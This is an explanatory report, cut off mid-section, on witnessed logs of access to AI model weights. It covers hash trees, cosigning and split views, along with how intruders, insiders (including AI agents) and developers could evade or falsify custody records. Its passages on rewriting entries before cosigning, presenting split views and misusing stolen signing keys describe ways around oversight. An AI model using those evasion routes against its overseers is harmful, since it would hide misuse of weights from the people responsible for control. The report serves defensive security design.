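# Whose misbehavior an externally witnessed weight-access log is meant to expose

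## What a weight-access log records and what an outside witness checks

A weight-access log has an entry for each time a person or program reads, copies, moves, decrypts or deletes an AI model's weights. The model's developer keeps the log. Outside parties called witnesses can periodically countersign a short fingerprint of it, after which nobody can alter an old entry without the change being detectable. The method comes from the public logs used to guard website certificates. Its use for model weights is still mostly a proposal, so much of the evidence on what it could achieve comes from those certificate logs, cases of insiders who abused their access, and the verification of arms-control treaties. A developer that wants such a log has to decide early whose misbehavior it should expose, because that determines who must witness the log and what the entries must contain.

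### Weights, and what counts as access to them

An AI model's weights are the very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The software that runs them is fairly standard, so anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A copy gives the same answers as the original and costs almost nothing to make compared with training. Whoever takes the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it to remove restraints built into the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights. Developers have no control over a stolen copy either.

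Copying also leaves the original in place, so a developer learns of a copy mainly from records made at the time.

The events that belong in those records depend on how developers store and use weights. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a security guide from the American research institute RAND, recommends encrypting weights, restricting access to authorized personnel and keeping the files on secure servers rather than local devices. It also advises regular backups, each of which is another copy to account for. In routine use, a deployment program might copy an encrypted file to a server, obtain the key, decrypt the file and load the weights into the memory of the chips that run the model. Each of these steps is an access. Decryption deserves particular attention because a thief can't use an encrypted file without the key. The log should also record deletions, since otherwise nobody could use it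 to work out how many copies remain. A customer who asks the model a question does not access the weights in this sense, because the customer receives text and the weights stay on the server.

Some of this bookkeeping is already part of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, providers should keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that hold the parameters (weights) of unreleased models, according to *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. They should also prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices and protect the weights in transport, at rest and in temporary storage. A company can check its registry, which lists where the weights are at one moment, against its log, which records the events that put them there. The registry, the log and the record of who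 holds the keys together make up the developer's custody record, its full account of where its weights are and who has held them. The code also covers physical access, which matters because storage software won't record someone carrying a disk out of a building.

### A log of four entries

Suppose a developer has a model M and a log that is one day old. The entries in this example are invented and simpler than real ones.

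| Entry | Time | Who | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:14 | deployment program | copies the encrypted weights of M from main storage to server 12 |
| 2 | Monday 09:16 | deployment program | decrypts them on server 12 and loads them into memory |
| 3 | Monday 15:40 | engineer 207 | reads part of the weights in main storage |
| 4 | Monday 19:05 | deployment program | deletes the copy on server 12 |

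Anyone with the right permissions could change entry 3 in an ordinary file and leave no trace. Hashing makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash, and the same data always give the same hash. With a sound hash function, changing a single character produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two different pieces of data with the same hash.

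The developer first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash is left. The structure is a Merkle tree and the last hash is its root. Written out by the rules of *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, the specification for logs of website certificates, the calculation for four entries looks like this, with H for the hash function:

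```
L1 = H(0, entry 1)      L2 = H(0, entry 2)
L3 = H(0, entry 3)      L4 = H(0, entry 4)

P  = H(1, L1, L2)       Q  = H(1, L3, L4)

R4 = H(1, P, Q)         the root of the four-entry log
```

The 0 and the 1 mark whether the input is an entry or a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass one off as the other. Every entry feeds into R4. If someone changes entry 3, then L3, Q and the root also change.

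The developer now writes down the log's name, the number of entries (four) and the root R4, and adds a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. This signed note is called a checkpoint, and it stays the same size however long the log becomes. In machine learning, "checkpoint" usually means a saved copy of a model's weights, but for logs it means only this signed note.

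On Tuesday morning engineer 207 copies the weights from main storage to a research server, and the log gains a fifth entry. Five entries do not fill a balanced tree, so the rules keep the first four together as a block and join the newcomer to it:

```
L5 = H(0, entry 5)
R5 = H(1, R4, L5)       the root of the five-entry log
```

Anyone who kept Monday's checkpoint can check whether the first four entries have changed. The developer hands over Tuesday's checkpoint, which contains R5, and a consistency proof, which here is the single hash L5. The checker combines L5 with R4 from Monday's checkpoint and compares the result with R5. If they match, the new log is the old one plus one entry.

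If someone had rewritten entry 3 overnight, perhaps to replace engineer 207 with the deployment program, the root of the first four entries would change, and so would the root of all five. The checker would still combine L5 with the old R4, and the result would not match the new root. To pass the check, the forger would have to find another value that gives the forged root when hashed with the genuine R4, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound. The same check detects removed or reordered entries.

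Later proofs usually need a few more hashes. When the log grows from five entries to seven, the developer supplies R4, L5, L6 and L7. The checker first rebuilds R5 from R4 and L5 to confirm that they match the checkpoint already on file, then builds the seven-entry root from all four hashes. The number of hashes grows very slowly with the size of the log. For a log of *n* entries, Laurie and colleagues give an upper limit of log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one. A log with a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

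The tree also lets a developer prove that a single entry is in the log without revealing the others. To show an investigator entry 3, the developer hands over that entry with L4 and P. The investigator hashes the entry to get L3, combines it with L4 to get Q, and then combines P with Q, which should give R4.

None of this stops a developer from rewriting its log if no one outside has kept Monday's checkpoint. The developer can change entry 3, recompute the tree and sign the new root with the same key, and the new version will pass the same checks as the old one. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a design for records of AI-assisted work, describes the same weakness in a simpler structure, a chain of linked hashes, which needs an outside anchor because whoever controls the storage can recompute the whole chain. Witnesses provide that anchor for a weight-access log.

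### What a witness does

The method goes back to Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*. The paper is about organizations whose signatures many computers accept without question, such as certificate issuers, time services and log operators. A thief who steals such an organization's secret key can sign false statements and show them only to chosen victims, and the organization may never find out. Syta and colleagues proposed that the organization send every statement to a group of independent witnesses before issuing it, and that users reject any statement without enough witness signatures. An attacker then has to corrupt many witnesses as well, or submit the false statement to honest ones and risk exposure.

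For logs, C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications, has turned the idea into a short protocol, the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. A witness in this protocol is an online service with a name and a public key, and it holds a list of the logs it has agreed to watch. For each log it needs to remember only the latest checkpoint it signed. An exchange runs as follows:

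1. The log's operator sends the size of the log at the last checkpoint the witness signed, a consistency proof from that size to the present one, and the new checkpoint.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature on the new checkpoint. It turns away logs it does not know and signatures from keys it does not trust.
3. It compares the old size in the request with the size in its own record. If the two differ, it refuses and returns the size it has on file.
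4. It verifies the consistency proof. If the log has not grown at all, it checks that the root is the same as before.
5. It stores the new checkpoint, and only then returns its own signature with the time attached. This is the cosignature.

In the example, the witness holds a note of the log's size, four, and its root, R4. On Tuesday it receives the old size (four), the hash L5 and a checkpoint with size five and root R5. It computes H(1, R4, L5), gets R5, replaces its note and signs the checkpoint. If someone had altered an earlier entry, the result would not have matched the checkpoint's root and the witness would have refused to sign.

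The protocol requires the witness to do the comparison and the storing as one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two requests arrived at almost the same moment, one for a log of 100 entries and one for the same log at 110, the witness might sign the longer one, then process the shorter one and record the size as 100. The operator could then replace the last ten entries, and the witness would accept the replacements even though it had already signed the originals.

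A witness that refuses a request may keep it, since it could be evidence that the log's operator has misbehaved. One failed proof is weak evidence, because it may come from a bug in the program that assembles proofs. Such a bug can't explain two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries and different roots, because no consistency proof between them can exist. C2SP's specification for checkpoints, *tlog checkpoint*, forbids a log to sign such a pair. Even then, the pair proves only that somebody used the signing key twice, and that could be the company, an employee or someone who stole the key.

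A witness cannot vouch for anything the operator did to the log before the witness first saw it. The witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare at that point, so the protocol has it accept the first one with an empty proof. The operator can also rewrite new entries until a witness has signed a checkpoint that covers them. If the developer requests cosignatures once a day, in the evening, an intruder who copies the weights at ten in the morning has until then to remove the evidence from the log. A backdated entry is easier to spot, because an entry dated Monday but added on Tuesday will appear after the checkpoint that the witness signed and dated on Monday night.

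Syta and colleagues built a system that collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds. They judged that simply collecting separate signatures was practical for tens of witnesses, or perhaps a few hundred. A developer with a handful of witnesses would be well within that range, so speed and cost are unlikely to decide whether anyone adopts the scheme.

### What a witness does not learn

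The witness in the example never sees an entry. It receives only a name, a number, a root and some hashes, which don't reveal that engineer 207 exists. This makes the arrangement tolerable for a developer, whose access records would help a thief. Two small leaks remain. The number of entries rises with every access, so the witness can see how often the weights are accessed. Also, the proof for the step from four entries to five was the hash of entry 5 itself, so a witness that could guess the entry's likely wording could hash its guesses and look for a match. The developer can close this second leak by including a long random number in every entry and keeping it secret.

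The witness also doesn't learn whether an entry is true. Engineer 207 may have copied the weights for an approved experiment or for a foreign buyer, and the hashes work equally well in both cases. *Transparency Logs*, an article on transparency.dev, a website for people who build such systems, warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs." It compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which record every theft, but if no one watches the footage, the shop finds out at the next stock count. Witnesses check that the record hasn't been altered. Someone else must read the entries and know enough about the developer's work to judge whether each is proper. Certificate logging calls this party a monitor, though "reader" is plainer.

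A reader has to do more than a witness. As transparency.dev points out, a log cannot prove that its search results are complete, so a reader who asks only for "all copies of model M" may unknowingly get a partial list. The reader can avoid this by downloading the whole log and checking it against a cosigned checkpoint.

Syta and colleagues had given witnesses a somewhat larger role. Their witnesses could compare the time on a statement with their own clocks, or check a statement against a published policy and refuse to sign if it did not conform. Syta and colleagues still expected witnesses to miss some false statements, because often only the organization issuing a statement has the information to tell whether it is true. The same is usually true of weight access, since the developer knows which experiments it approved and an outside witness does not.

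Nakrani's design assumes that accesses are recorded honestly at the moment of capture, and a hash tree cannot reveal an access that nobody entered. An entry might also refer to something other than a real model's weights. *Proof of retention*, a proposal for AI companies to prove that they still hold the weights of retired models, relies on a registered fingerprint of the file. It concedes that a company could register a file of zeros and keep that instead, so an auditor has to inspect the original file to connect the fingerprint with a real model.

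### Split views

Suppose the developer prepares two versions of Tuesday's log. Entry 5 records the copy to the research server in the first version and a harmless read in the second. Both versions begin with the same four entries, so both pass a consistency check against Monday's checkpoint. The developer shows the first to its own security team and the second to a regulator, and each accepts the version it sees. This is a split view, which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda describes in his talk *Modern Transparency Logs* as presenting different versions of a log to hide data.

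A single witness that received both versions would sign the first and refuse the second, because they have the same length but different roots. The developer can get around this by sending each version to a different witness. People who use the log therefore usually require several cosignatures on the same checkpoint, called a quorum, before relying on it. The number needed depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* likewise explains that one witness is enough to prove that a log only grows, while guarding against split views takes a set of them. The set helps only if everyone who relies on the log uses the same one. If the security team trusts three witnesses and the regulator trusts three others, the developer can keep a separate history for each group. The C2SP protocol does not yet specify how readers obtain checkpoints with enough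 cosignatures to be sure that everyone sees the same log.

Certificate Transparency set the pattern for externally witnessed logs. Certification authorities, the companies that vouch for the identity of websites, enter the certificates they issue in public append-only logs, where the owner of a web address can look for certificates it did not expect. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can defeat these checks by showing different clients inconsistent views. Their specification leaves the remedy to others, so they conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

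### Where things stand in late 2026

Tools for keeping and witnessing public logs are already in use for other purposes. Developers built Sigstore, which records software signatures in a public log, after the 2020 attack in which intruders slipped malicious code into updates from the software company SolarWinds. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) traces Sigstore's approach to Certificate Transparency. transparency.dev reports that custodians hold 15 purpose-built witness devices, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, stakes its reputation on that network. When outsiders rely on a log to check its own operator, 15 devices under one organization protect them less than 15 independently run devices would.

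Most proposals from researchers and companies for AI systems do not include outside witnesses. RuntimeGuard-AI V2, the prototype in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), keeps signed, tamper-evident records of an AI system's policy decisions, but the paper says it has no witness protocol and works only as a local evidence mechanism. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests Merkle trees as one possible way to protect records of a developer's models and their outputs from tampering. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration runs on synthetic evidence, not on real chips.

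Limited searches of the web, news and research papers found no frontier developer that says it runs a weight-access log with outside witnesses, though one may exist unannounced, since companies withhold details of their security. The nearest public commitment is in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals as of October 19, 2026 include "comprehensive, centralized records" of all critical AI development activities by January 1, 2027. AI systems would search these records for security threats and for worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". The records could well include accesses to weights, but the roadmap does not mention outside countersigners. As described, they would help Anthropic watch its staff, AI agents and attackers, but would not give a regulator an independent check on Anthropic.

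Legal pressure to protect weights is growing. Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* that an Illinois law, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to adopt safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorized access to model weights. Those duties concern what others might do to a developer's weights. A witnessed log could also provide evidence about what the developer does with them, so there are three possible suspects.

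The intruder is someone who breaks into the developer's systems, takes the weights and may edit the log to hide the theft. The insider is a person or AI agent with permitted access who uses it for something the developer never approved. The developer misbehaves when the company, as a whole or through its leadership, gives regulators or partners a false account of where its weights are and who has held them.

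## What it takes for a log to expose someone

A log exposes a party when it provides evidence that the party broke a stated rule and an outsider can check that evidence without trusting whoever presents it. Much of what a log shows does not meet this standard. For example, a regulator who finds an access missing from a developer's log has good reason to worry, but may be unable to tell whether a thief, an engineer, the company's management or a faulty disk caused the gap.

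### Suspicion and proof

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) distinguishes suspected from proven misbehavior in networks of computers whose owners do not trust one another. Every computer keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives, links each entry to the previous one with a hash, and signs the hashes it gives to others. A small group of other computers fetches the log and replays it on a reference copy of the same software. If the replay produces different messages from those in the log, the computer that kept the log has departed from its program. The paper calls the checking computers witnesses, but they see every entry, so for a weight-access log they would count as readers.

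One computer "exposes" another when it holds proof of misbehavior that any third computer can check. It only "suspects" a computer that hasn't answered a message or a request for its log, because the network may just be slow. The suspicion ends when the computer answers. Exposure is permanent, because the signed evidence stays valid even after the exposed computer deletes its old log entries. Witnesses of a weight-access log could work the same way. If the developer sent no consistency proof on Tuesday, the witnesses would suspect it, and a valid proof on Wednesday would end the suspicion.

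Haeberlen and colleagues wanted the system to be complete and accurate. Completeness means that whenever a fault affects a correctly working computer, a computer that took part in the fault is eventually exposed or permanently suspected. Accuracy means that no correctly working computer ever exposes another correctly working one or suspects it forever.

*Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) builds a general definition of accountability on similar demands, for protocols that depend on partly trusted parties such as notaries and authorities. When misbehavior makes a protocol miss its goal, a judge examining the evidence must blame at least one party that misbehaved and must never blame an honest one. The paper also proves that verifiability, meaning that people can tell whether a protocol has reached its goal, is a restricted form of accountability. A witnessed log provides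 verifiability fairly easily, because anyone can see that the history has forked. Accountability is harder to achieve, because a verdict such as "either the developer or someone who got hold of its signing key" may be correct without settling whom to blame.

Exposure also comes after the harm. Haeberlen and colleagues caution that accountability alone is not enough when a fault has irreversible effects, such as a cash machine paying out money. A developer likewise cannot call back a copy of its weights. The prospect of exposure may still deter an engineer who expects to stay at the company, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

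### Who makes a claim and who can check it

A log can expose a lie only if someone has made a statement that could be false. The *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for Google's open-source log software Trillian, is a method for identifying that statement. It defines four roles. A *claimant* makes a claim in a signed statement. A *believer* relies on the claim to do something it would not do if the claim were false. A *verifier* can find out whether the claim is true, and an *arbiter* acts if it is false. One company may hold several roles, and several companies may share one.

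With website certificates, the claimant is a certification authority, which claims that it is authorized to certify a particular key for a particular web address. The browser is the believer, because it relies on the certificate when it connects. The owner of the address is the verifier, because only the owner knows whether they requested the certificate. The browser's maker is the arbiter, because it can remove the authority from its list of trusted issuers. Public logs let the owner find every certificate that a browser might accept.

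Two cases in Dowling, Günther and colleagues (2016), *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*, suggest how much it matters what the verifier can see. In July 2011, before such logs existed, an intruder obtained a certificate for google.com from the Dutch authority DigiNotar, and the fraud came to light only on August 28, after attacks on users in Iran. In September 2015, Google employees discovered that the authority Thawte had issued certificates Google had not requested, within three days of their issue.

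Google could recognize those certificates as wrong and had a strong interest in looking for them. Other logs have different verifiers. Anyone can check the log of modules for the programming language Go, as transparency.dev explains, because the error to look for is two different hashes for one version of a module. In Sigstore, the log of software signatures, only the person named in an entry can tell whether the signature is really theirs. A weight-access log is closer to Sigstore, but the person named in an entry may be the one misbehaving. If engineer 207 copied the weights on Tuesday for a foreign buyer, the engineer knows that better than anyone but is very unlikely to report it. The developer has to find a verifier who knows enough about the work to judge why the weights were copied and has no reason to hide the answer.

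Trillian's documentation also requires the claimant to sign the statement, so that nobody can alter or disown it. A reader must be able to derive the claim from the statement alone, and the claim must be falsifiable. Entry 3 of the example log, "engineer 207 reads part of the weights in main storage", fails if the worry is misuse, because it makes no claim about purpose that anyone could refute.

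A claim with several parts needs a verifier for each part. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that copies of model M are on servers 12 and 15 and nowhere else. An inspector can visit the two servers, but nobody can search everywhere else. The regulator can therefore never fully confirm the claim, but could catch the developer in a false statement by finding a copy on a third server.

The table fills in the roles for the three suspects.

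| | Intruder | Insider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim at risk | "This is the full and unaltered log of accesses" | "This access was for the approved task named in the entry" | "This custody record covers every copy of our weights" |
| Who makes it | The developer's logging service, which the intruder may control | The person or AI agent that asks for access | The company, through whoever signs the record |
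| Who relies on it | The developer's security team | The colleague or system that releases the weights or the key | Regulators and partners |
| Who can check it | Witnesses, for changes to old entries; the keeper of an independent record, for missing ones | A reader who knows the approved work and does not answer to the person who asked | The keeper of an independent record, or an inspector with access to the sites |
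| Who acts if it is false | The developer, perhaps with the police | The developer's security staff and management | A regulator that can impose penalties, or a partner that can end a contract |

When the suspect is an intruder or an insider, the developer relies on the log and acts on its findings. When the developer is the suspect, it makes the claim, and other parties have to check it and act. A company that has built a log for its own security team may have filled every role needed for intruders and insiders, but none of the outside roles needed when the company itself is the suspect.

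The role of arbiter is easy to leave vague. *The Claimant Model*, a tutorial from Google TrustFabric, uses the example of an imaginary phone maker that logs its software updates. It lists the maker's own security team, a regulator, the technology press and security companies as arbiters. The design notes of Sigsum, a log for software checksums, name no official body to act on some false claims by publishers. They rely instead on damage to the publisher's reputation. Bad press might also hurt an AI developer, but a regulator that relies on a custody record to enforce a law would want its own sanction.

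Trillian's documentation distinguishes believers who act before the check from those who wait for it. It advises more checking as the possible loss grows. For weights, this would favor letting routine loads onto known servers proceed immediately but blocking a full copy to a new location until someone approves it.

### Three strengths of evidence

The developer described earlier made two versions of Tuesday's log, one for its security team and one for a regulator. Each has five entries and a signed checkpoint, but the roots differ. Anyone with the log's public key can verify both signatures and see the conflict without reading an entry or trusting the person who presents the pair. This is the strongest evidence a log can provide, and it requires no judgment about anyone's motives.

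What it proves is narrow, however. At most one of the two histories can be the true record, and both may be false.

Checkpoints of different lengths are harder to use. Suppose the security team holds a checkpoint for five entries and the regulator holds one for seven, from the other version of the log. Nobody can tell from the two roots alone that they belong to different histories. PeerReview handles the same problem with a challenge, in which a checker presents two signed hashes and demands the log entries between them. An honest computer can always supply these. Likewise, a developer with one honest log can always produce a consistency proof between two of its checkpoints. If a developer keeps failing to produce one, the regulator has grounds for lasting suspicion, and can turn that suspicion into proof by obtaining the entries behind both checkpoints.

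An independent record can reveal an omission from the log, which comparing checkpoints cannot do. Suppose an outside company holds the decryption keys, and its records show that it released the key for model M at 02:10 on Wednesday, but the developer's log has no decryption at that time. Someone who trusts the company will conclude that the log is missing an access. Others may wonder whether the company's clock was wrong, or whether the company is covering up its own mistake.

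Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log can be in perfect order, and only nearby stations or a satellite image would reveal the error. They also describe an accomplice, a computer that detects another computer's misbehavior but passes on only the messages that look correct, so everyone further along the line sees nothing wrong. A cloud host that depends on the developer for much of its income could become such an accomplice, so the value of a second record depends on how independent its keeper is.

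A signed receipt makes evidence of an omission much stronger. In PeerReview, the sender and the receiver of a message each get a signed commitment that the other has logged it. In Certificate Transparency, a log gives whoever submits a certificate a signed promise to include it within a set time. A key custodian could insist on a similar promise from the developer's log before releasing a key. If the entry doesn't appear by the deadline, the custodian can prove to anyone that the promise was broken by showing the developer's signed promise together with the full list of entries behind a later checkpoint. Receipts cover only accesses that go through the custodian, so there is no receipt when an intruder copies weights from a server's memory after the custodian has released the key.

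The weakest evidence is an accurate entry that looks suspicious. For example, a log might correctly show, with every witness's signature, that Engineer 207 copied the weights to a research server on Tuesday. A reader may find this odd because the engineer normally works on something else, but that only justifies asking the engineer or a manager about it.

Haeberlen and colleagues could turn a recorded action into proof because they assumed that a correct computer always produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so a replay shows what the computer should have done. A reader could check simple automated access this way, for instance by confirming that the deployment program decrypts weights only on servers from an approved list. But a reader can't replay engineer 207, and an AI agent that works on open-ended research tasks is not much easier to predict.

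The rules also limit what anyone can prove. In one of PeerReview's examples, users of a shared storage system choose how much space to contribute. If the rules allow a contribution of zero, checking cannot expose a freeloader, but requiring a minimum contribution makes freeloading detectable. If a developer lets researchers copy weights to any research server, engineer 207's copy breaks no rule, whatever it was for. If instead every copy needs an approval, and the entry cites an approval for a different model, the two records conflict. Anyone who trusts the approval record can then see the violation without guessing at motives. A developer can therefore decide in advance, by setting its access rules, how many odd entries will count as evidence.

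A log can expose misbehavior only if someone reads its entries. In *Threat model outline, attack model*, a mailing-list debate about Certificate Transparency, Laurie (2014) agreed that the system does not help owners whose certificates nobody monitors.

### A key is not a person

The same two conflicting checkpoints, byte for byte, can result whether an intruder with a stolen key forged a second history, an administrator forged one to hide their own copying, or the company's leadership ordered a cleaner version for the regulator. Staff could also cause the conflict by accident if they restored the log server from an old backup and it began signing new entries on top of an outdated list.

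PeerReview avoids this problem through its definitions. It assumes that each key belongs to one computer and that a faulty computer cannot forge a correct one's signature. A computer counts as faulty whether it broke down, an attacker took it over or its owner tampered with it. That is enough when the goal is only to isolate a bad machine. An employer deciding whether to dismiss the administrator, or a regulator deciding whether to fine the company, needs to know which of these happened.

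The engineers who standardized Certificate Transparency also faced this question. In *Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency*, Kent (2017) classified the possible attacks for a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which issues internet standards. He divides them first by whether the certification authority that issued a bad certificate did so maliciously, then by whether the certificate is in a log, whether the log and any outside monitor are honest, whether the owner of the web address checks the logs itself, and whether the browser performs its own checks. Kent produced the last version in October 2018, and the draft later expired without becoming a standard.

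Kent's first division depends on intent, which outsiders can't observe directly. He acknowledges that an authority tricked into issuing a certificate acts just as a malicious one would, and that criminals might extort an authority or its staff. He puts undetected break-ins at authorities and logs in a separate category.

Kent's analysis gives some clues for telling the cases apart. An authority that made a mistake should have its own record of the certificate, while one that was attacked may have none. Once the problem is discovered, an honest authority should help the victim undo the damage. He also thought that a malicious log would keep showing different views to different people, but that an honest log that had been compromised was unlikely to.

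These clues carry over to weights reasonably well. If a developer learns of two conflicting checkpoints, replaces its key and opens its systems to investigators, an outside thief becomes a more plausible explanation. If the split views continue for months after the warning, the company itself becomes more suspect. But this evidence is circumstantial, because a skilled intruder can remain in a network for a long time and a guilty company can convincingly pretend to cooperate. Kent expected each new use of the technique to need its own attack model.

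Dowling and colleagues regrouped the threats from an earlier version of Kent's draft by who misbehaves (the log, a monitor, whoever submits certificates, or the user's browser). They judged two suitable for mathematical proof: a log that shows different views, and a monitor that tries to frame an honest log. They proved that a dishonest log cannot forge a consistency proof, or a proof that an entry is in the log, as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

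They also prove that a malicious monitor cannot make an honest log appear to have broken a promise to include an entry. To prove the accusation, the monitor would have to present a signed promise for an entry that is missing from the log. An honest log includes everything it promises, so the monitor would have to forge the promise or break the hash function. This proof therefore also requires that nobody else can produce the log's signature.

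The result means that hostile readers and witnesses can't fabricate evidence that an AI developer broke a promise to log an entry. It doesn't protect the developer from a thief who has the signing key, because the thief can sign promises the developer never made and then point out that the entries are missing. That evidence would pass every mathematical check even though the developer was innocent. Anyone who wants to blame the developer because of its signature must first establish who could have used the key. A developer can make this easier by keeping the key in a hardware device that requires two named people to approve each change to how the key is used, and by having an outside party hold a record of those approvals.

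Dowling and colleagues left out threats in which someone fails to act, such as a monitor that notices a bad certificate and tells nobody. They considered contracts a better remedy for these than cryptography. The reader of a weight-access log could fail in the same way. If the developer pays the reader, their contract needs to require warnings the developer may not welcome.

### The suspects in security frameworks

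A developer is likely to design its log around the threats in the security framework it already follows. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, provides an influential scale for such frameworks. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights in it. The report estimates how feasible each is for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 3 crime syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies, and level 5 should withstand their top-priority operations.

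The scale measures how capable a thief is. It does not cover a company that lies about its own weights, because the company does not need to steal them. Later work has mostly kept this focus on the attacker's ability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for defending against the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies five similar levels, also based on the attacker's ability, to the research ideas behind models. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect weights.

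Anthropic now goes further in naming people inside the company. In May 2025, the security standard it applied excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July and that Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use that access to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on employees "up to and including the company's CEO". This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

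A chief executive is a borderline case. If the CEO secretly gives the weights to a business partner against the board's wishes, the CEO is an insider who has abused access. If the board approves the transfer and the developer then leaves it out of its custody record, the developer itself is the culprit. The log entry for the copy could be the same in both cases, and Anthropic's recommendation is aimed at the first.

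The policy also lets outsiders examine the company. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic must assess a risk report when it covers highly capable models and its public version omits important information. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Both reviews allow for mistakes by the company, and the risk report reviewers can publish their disagreements. But those reviewers work mainly from Anthropic's own report, and the yearly check covers procedure rather than outcomes. As the policy describes them, neither review compares Anthropic's account of where its weights are with a record kept by someone else.

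It is harder to tell whom OpenAI is guarding against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog about the 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework, called for transparent external auditing and a discussion of which threats and actors OpenAI did and did not plan to withstand. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described that framework as still the foundation of its approach, and published a second one to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. By August the company was rewriting the older framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 18, 2026, is largely about containing, testing and monitoring the models. An AI agent that has permission to handle weights is an insider, so this emphasis would favor a log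 that the company's own security staff can read quickly.

A different RAND report, on how the US government and AI companies could strengthen the industry's security, comes closest to treating the developer as a suspect. It draws on rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, and counts compliance verification and enforcement among the four foundations of a working system. Verification and enforcement are useful only if a company's own assurance may be wrong. The report is about whether developers meet security requirements, not whether they tell the truth about their copies of the weights, but an authority that can check compliance and punish failures could also act on a false custody record.

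## Outside intruders who edit the log

An outsider who breaks in and copies the weights wants to remove the theft from the log. An honest developer and its witnesses both want a complete record, so they can share more with each other than they could if the developer were the suspect. They have to work out which entries an intruder inside the developer's systems could still change, and for how long.

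### How often intruders tamper with logs

*M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of break-in investigations by the security company Mandiant in 2025, reports that intruders removed traces of their activity 24.8% of the time, apparently as a share of cases. Most of this was ordinary file deletion. Intruders cleared Windows event logs in 4.6% of cases, switched off Windows event logging in 4.4%, and cleared Linux or Mac system logs in 0.5%. The true rates may be higher, since investigators find less evidence when intruders clean up well.

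Logs also go missing for more ordinary reasons. *Nowhere, man* (2026), Sophos' review of 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, lists missing logs as the second most common of its miscellaneous findings, after weak login checks. Usually the logs were simply unavailable. Cases in which the victim had not kept them long enough doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep records for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. In an earlier Sophos report, intruders were responsible more often. They had disabled or wiped the logs in 82% of the cases where logs were missing, according to Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases*.

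Cisco Talos (2026) found insufficient logging in 42% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 18% the quarter before. Some victims had kept logs only on the device itself, where the intruders deleted them. Others had logs that were overwritten within hours. In several cases investigators could not tell how the intruder got in or how much data was taken.

Most of these victims are not AI developers, and 84% of the Sophos cases came from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. A state agency trying to steal a frontier model would probably try harder to hide. Still, based on these figures, intruders seem to wipe logs often enough that a developer should plan for it, and at least as many logs seem to be lost through neglect. Witnesses guard against tampering, but they don't help if the developer discards its log entries after a week.

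### Keys that change with every entry

The older defense needs no regular contact with an outsider. In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey, and separately Bellare and Yee, considered a machine that writes its own log until an intruder takes it over. Such a machine can attach an authentication code to each entry, a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key. A fixed key achieves little, because the intruder finds it on the machine and computes valid codes for forged entries. The remedy is to replace the key after every entry and destroy the old one:

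```
code 1 = MAC(K1, entry 1)      K2 = H(K1), then erase K1
code 2 = MAC(K2, entry 2)      K3 = H(K2), then erase K2
code 3 = MAC(K3, entry 3)      K4 = H(K3), then erase K3
code 4 = MAC(K4, entry 4)      K5 = H(K4), then erase K4
```

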